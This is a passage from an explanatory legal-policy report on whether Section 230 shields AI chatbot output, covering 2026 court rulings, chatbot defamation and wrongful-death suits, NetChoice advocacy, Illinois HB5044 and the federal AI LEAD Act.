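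Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticised the decision on behalf of the EFF. She pointed out that in the Roommates.com case a larger panel of the same court had said Section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The new opinion does not discuss that passage. The judges admitted that their court had used "immunity" loosely, but said none of its earlier decisions had considered whether a company could appeal immediately. Cope warned that small services would remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits they could not afford to fight. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, defended the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

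Under the decision, companies can still use Section 230 to win a motion to dismiss. But a company that loses the motion must now go through discovery and perhaps a trial before an appeals court can correct a mistake, unless the trial judge permits an early appeal. The judge had refused Meta that permission for an earlier ruling in the same litigation. Meta faced a trial due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026).

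The ruling partly weakens the coalition's argument about S. 1993. Section 230 never guaranteed freedom from discovery, so the bill would have taken away a less secure protection than the coalition suggested. But the ruling also supports the argument by making the first decision on a motion to dismiss more important. If S. 1993 were law and a judge wrongly accepted a thin allegation about AI, the company would usually have to pay for discovery or settle before it could appeal.

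### NetChoice on AI liability in 2026

NetChoice returned to AI liability when Illinois considered the Chatbot Provider Liability Act (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026). The bill would treat a chatbot as a product and make its provider strictly liable for injuries the chatbot caused to users, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Injured users could sue for damages and recover their lawyers' fees. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, also treats AI systems as products.

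In testimony dated 1 May 2026, NetChoice (2026) argued that AI systems are not products in the relevant sense. A brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory, and an engineer can foresee how it might fail and trace an injury back to the defect. An AI system, by contrast, changes through updates and retraining. The same output can help one user and harm another, depending on what the user asked and how they understood the answer. NetChoice said no developer could predict every failure.

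The difference is real but smaller than NetChoice claimed. A medicine, which NetChoice classed with brake pads as predictable, can also help one patient and harm another, and some side effects are discovered only after it goes on sale. NetChoice's objection to the wording of HB5044 was stronger, because the bill does not clearly explain what it means for a provider to cause an injury. A user who ignored a warning might still have a claim. NetChoice also called the definition of a chatbot too broad, as it had the definition of generative AI in 2023. It argued that the chatbot definition could cover a page of Google search results, but the definition requires a system to simulate "interpersonal interactions", which a list of links does not do.

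NetChoice said Illinois should rely on its existing laws on fraud and negligence, under which a provider is liable for lying about its product or failing to take reasonable care. These laws are much more relevant to chatbots than the discrimination laws NetChoice had cited against S. 1993. But NetChoice again did not address whether Section 230 would block claims under these laws.

NetChoice warned of "unlimited liability" and said that companies would avoid developing AI applications altogether. It did not mention discovery costs or forced settlements, and its preferred remedy would not prevent them. To prove negligence, a plaintiff needs evidence of how the company designed and tested its chatbot, most of which is in the company's own files. Strict liability can simplify this part of a case because the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness.

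EPIC (2026), whose model bill was the basis for HB5044, testified in favour of it on 4 May, after the bill had stalled. The Illinois House had assigned it to a judiciary committee on 4 March and sent it back to the Rules Committee on 27 March, the last action in the official record. There is no record of a floor vote. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, still says the bill "would" make chatbots products.

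NetChoice came closer to the coalition's argument about costs in its comments to the FTC on 31 July 2026. The FTC was drafting a policy statement on AI accuracy and state AI laws under an executive order from President Trump. NetChoice asked the agency to publish lists of conflicting state laws, to spare smaller developers "the disproportionate costs of serving as legal test cases". It also asked for safe harbours (protection from enforcement) for companies that add safety features or follow state law in good faith. Because an FTC policy statement cannot override state laws, NetChoice asked the agency to recommend that Congress do so.

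As in Illinois, NetChoice argued that existing law already covers AI, this time citing Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. But injured people cannot sue under Section 5, so they would have to either sue under another law or rely on the FTC to act.

NetChoice also asked the FTC to distinguish the developer that trains a model from the company that builds a product with it. It argued that a developer should not be held responsible for choices its customer made without its knowledge, and that the company dealing with the public should make the necessary disclosures. This is sensible where the developer has no control over the product. But in NetChoice's example, that company was a startup selling a customer service assistant, so the proposal would place the duty on the smaller firm. The developers it would relieve include NetChoice members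 Google, Meta and xAI.

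## Whether Section 230 covers AI output, and the liability bills that followed

In its statements on S. 1993 and its Illinois testimony, NetChoice did not say whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. If a chatbot's words are the company's own content, Section 230 already does not protect them, and S. 1993 would only have confirmed that. The bill would then mainly have affected services that host users' posts, which do have protection to lose. If the words are someone else's content, the bill would have taken a defence away from every company that runs a chatbot.

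### The arguments for and against coverage

Jess Miers argued that Section 230 covers AI output in a March 2023 Techdirt article, which the Congressional Research Service quoted that December. She wrote that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input". It produces text only when users prompt it, and other people wrote the text it learned from. On this view, a chatbot resembles a search engine or an autocomplete feature, both of which courts have protected. The Congressional Research Service added that a court might call the process a neutral tool, since the same process can produce libel for one user and harmless text for another.

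Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Senator Ron Wyden, told the Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Wyden also opposed extending the law to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Their opinions do not bind judges, who have to apply the words Congress enacted. But Cox sits on NetChoice's board, so NetChoice would have had to contradict one of its own directors to claim immunity for chatbots.

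Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher, expected courts to find that language models develop content, because they draft text on request and write their own summaries of search results. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that if Section 230 protected the company behind a chatbot, a person the chatbot libelled might have nobody to sue, since the user only asked a question in the example of the schoolteacher falsely accused of fraud.

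The text of the law favours Cox and Perault. A company is a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for the content, so Miers's evidence that prompts and training data come from other people doesn't rule out the company's own contribution. The autocomplete cases are also weaker support for immunity than they seem, because an accusation the system invented cannot reflect connections that other people had already made. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist suing Google, made a similar point in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* against the argument that chatbots merely "remix" what they have learned.

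Miers has since changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the developers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She still thinks a company with reasonable safeguards should not be liable if a user deliberately bypasses them, and that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley took a middle position, placing AI products on a spectrum between a search engine that retrieves text and a "creative engine" that writes it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, similarly told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that immunity often still applies when AI extracts quotations and sources, but that chatbots usually do more than that.

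Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the schoolteacher was convicted of fraud. If a chatbot quotes the report word for word, the falsehood came from the newspaper and the company has a good argument for protection. If the chatbot adds a prison sentence the newspaper never mentioned, the company has no such argument for the addition. This middle view is the most persuasive because courts already ask who contributed the unlawful part.

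It also means that S. 1993 would have gone beyond confirming existing law on chatbots, because the company would have lost its protection even for the faithful quotation. Brown criticised the bill as a blanket ban and preferred to let courts settle the details case by case.

### Chatbot lawsuits fought without Section 230

Companies have so far defended the best-known lawsuits over chatbots' own words on grounds other than Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230, and a Georgia trial court granted it summary judgment on 19 May 2025, after discovery but before trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that ChatGPT's warnings would have stopped a reasonable person from taking the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's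 work on reducing such errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that the company had not invoked Section 230.

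In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let product liability and negligence claims proceed, treating the chatbot as a product and finding it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care. The judge said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The parties settled on 7 January 2026, according to the litigation tracker swspeech.pages.dev, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

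Starbuck's suit against Google is at an earlier stage. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of rape and a false claim that he has a criminal record. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication to other people, actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) or damages, according to the judge's opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The opinion does not mention Section 230.

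The ruling is weak evidence of who will win. At this stage, Delaware requires a plaintiff to show only that success is possible. Adams accepted for now the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people, and Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams also put off Google's argument about disclaimers until after discovery, though a similar argument had helped OpenAI against Walters.

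The companies' silence suggests that they doubt the defence would work, since Section 230 is most valuable on a motion to dismiss. But silence is not a concession, and they may have tactical reasons for it. Tran (2026) argued in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that AI companies want to keep both Section 230 and the First Amendment available, and to avoid risking a ruling that AI output is not speech, which she thought would destroy both defences. Her claim is doubtful for Section 230, because the statute covers "information" and does not mention speech in the constitutional sense.

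A simpler explanation is that the two defences are hard to combine. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected expression will find it hard to argue that somebody else provided them. It could avoid this conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, but it would still have to identify the other provider.

These cases count against Hawley's 2023 claim that Section 230 kept injured families out of court. Garcia, whose case was very close to the ones he had in mind, sued, got past a motion to dismiss and reached a settlement without S. 1993. The parents of Adam Raine, who say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Hawley was right that a Section 230 defence remained available in theory, and OpenAI is likely to raise it against the Raines, according to swspeech.pages.dev.

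### Cases in which companies raised Section 230

Meta raised Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case over AI-generated text, and lost the argument. Three weeks later, in April 2026, Tran mistakenly wrote that nobody had materially raised it in such a case.

The plaintiffs had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after seeing scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had made the adverts with Meta's tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write variations on an advertiser's message. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the unlawful content.

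On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco rejected that defence at the motion-to-dismiss stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the central example, in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advert about making 10 percent a week. The tool repeated that offer and also wrote new adverts, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that the scammers might inspire such language, but Meta created it. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove that the tool wrote some of the false statements in the adverts they saw.

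This ruling is the clearest judicial support for the view that newly generated text is the company's own content. But it is one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed the ruling, thought Seeborg had gone further than necessary, because he could have held that Meta materially contributed to the adverts without calling it their creator. They warned that a creator can be directly liable for false advertising even if it did not know what its tool was being used for.

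Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta* the same day and held that Section 230 barred the claims. The plaintiffs complained of a similar scam, but they alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, not that its AI had written them. S. 1993 would not have changed the Section 230 ruling in *Bouck*, which the plaintiffs won under existing law. It could have helped the plaintiffs in *Suddeth*, but only if the system that promoted the adverts counted as generative AI.

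The law firm Finnegan had described *Bouck* as going to discovery, but Seeborg dismissed the case on 11 June 2026. According to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Meta argued that if it had helped write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud. A 1998 federal law bars suits of this kind under state law. The argument that Meta had helped write the statements, which had defeated its Section 230 defense, therefore led to the dismissal. In July another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits.

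Meta lost its Section 230 defence but still won eleven weeks later, a counterexample to the claim that a company without the defence faces ruin. However, the securities law would not help a company sued for libel or over a suicide.

Companies have had more success when the AI judged users' posts rather than writing anything. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), also decided by the federal trial court for Northern California, X kept its Section 230 protection although it had used generative AI to moderate content. The court found no authority that using AI removes the protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). S. 1993 would have changed the law most clearly in such cases, by supplying that authority and leaving a company in X's position to rely on the good-faith defence.

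No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output by early December 2026. In August, Crowell & Moring still called this a question of first impression, meaning courts had yet to settle it. The nearest appellate decisions concern recommendation algorithms, and they conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations to a child fell outside Section 230. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms remain protected.

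If other courts follow *Anderson*, a chatbot company will have little chance of winning immunity, because writing a sentence is a larger contribution than choosing a video. *Patterson* would not settle the question in the company's favor, because people had made the posts in that case. The Ninth Circuit may also be slow to rule on the question, because after *California v. Meta* most companies that lose a Section 230 motion there must wait until the end of the case to appeal.

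### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). Unlike S. 1993, it would create a right to sue, and its official summary lists no change to Section 230. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

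The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would classify AI systems as products. Injured people could sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. They would have to prove that the product caused the harm. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary of the bill. The law would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

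A deployer, meaning a business that uses or operates the system, would face a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a court would normally dismiss the deployer from a case in which the developer was a defendant. A shop that runs a chatbot as supplied would therefore face much less liability risk than the company that built it. In 2026, NetChoice asked the FTC for nearly the opposite when it sought to relieve developers of responsibility for their customers' choices.

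The definition of an AI system is much wider than the one NetChoice criticised in 2023. It covers software that can make or facilitate recommendations or decisions using any "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". An old-fashioned spellchecker would probably qualify. NetChoice's complaint about calculators, which was wrong about S. 1993, would be harder to dismiss here. But the wide definition would matter less, because a plaintiff would still have to show that a defect or broken promise caused harm.

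Carson told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 that legislation by Hawley and Durbin, apparently the AI LEAD Act, would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. The bill's summary contains no such provision. If a court decided that Section 230 covered a chatbot's answers, the developer could try to use it as a defense against the bill's new federal claim too.

Product liability may avoid that problem. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a lawsuit over an app's design proceed because the claim did not depend on treating the company as a publisher. A parent who sues over a chatbot's missing safeguards could use the same reasoning. A person suing over one false sentence would have more trouble presenting it as a design defect.

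Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, now support the bill, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. Its endorsers include children's safety groups, the AI company Bria and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

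NetChoice does not appear to have published a position on the AI LEAD Act, but it has opposed state bills on related subjects in Illinois and elsewhere. In March, NetChoice (2026) told Michigan senators that their LEAD for Kids Act, a separate bill with a similar name, would expose businesses to "unpredictable liability". That objection suggests how NetChoice would probably respond to the federal bill.

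### Repealing Section 230 or limiting state liability

S. 1993 does not appear to have been revived. Hawley has called for the full repeal of Section 230. A 2026 draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would repeal it entirely and impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. The draft would go much further than S. 1993, because a forum would lose its protection for users' posts whether or not it used AI. It would also abolish the good-faith defence for removing posts, which Hawley and Blumenthal had kept in S. 1993.

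The Commerce Committee, by then chaired by Ted Cruz, finally discussed Section 230 and AI at a hearing on 18 March 2026. The hearing marked the law's thirtieth anniversary and was not about S. 1993, but Carson used it to ask Congress to rule out immunity for AI output. He thought the existing text already did so, but feared that judges would extend the immunity anyway, as he believed they had after *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). That decision protected services even when they knew about harmful posts.

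Two days later the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress replace conflicting state laws with one national standard. Tran reported that it also recommended that Congress stop states from holding a developer responsible when somebody else uses its model unlawfully. States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

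The White House did not say whether Section 230 covers AI output, but its proposal would protect developers in some of the cases that had prompted S. 1993. If a man used an image generator to make an unlawful deepfake of a colleague, a state might be unable to hold the generator's developer liable, though the bill's sponsors had wanted victims to be able to sue such companies. The proposal applies much less clearly to a case like Garcia's, because the boy was the victim and had not used the chatbot to harm anyone else.

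Tran pointed out that many cases would fall between these two. If a state required a chatbot company to monitor conversations for signs of danger, the company could argue that the state was punishing it for what users did. A specific duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis, would be easier to defend.

The framework has no legal force of its own. Congress had evidently not enacted the override of state laws by the end of July 2026, since NetChoice was then still asking the FTC to recommend one.

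NetChoice has consistently supported a national approach to AI regulation. In 2025 it urged the Senate to keep a temporary pause on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the pause. NetChoice then applauded President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for a national framework. In March 2026 NetChoice cited the move towards federal rules as a reason for Connecticut not to regulate AI companions. The AI LEAD Act would not give NetChoice the uniformity it wants, because states could still pass stronger protections.

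Carson opposed overriding state law unless Congress replaced it with a working system of accountability. Otherwise, he argued, injured people would lose their state claims before they had federal ones. He suggested that Congress could require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with premiums based on how capable and risky their systems were. The White House proposal would leave some state laws in force, unlike the complete override he feared, but it would not give injured people a new federal right to sue.
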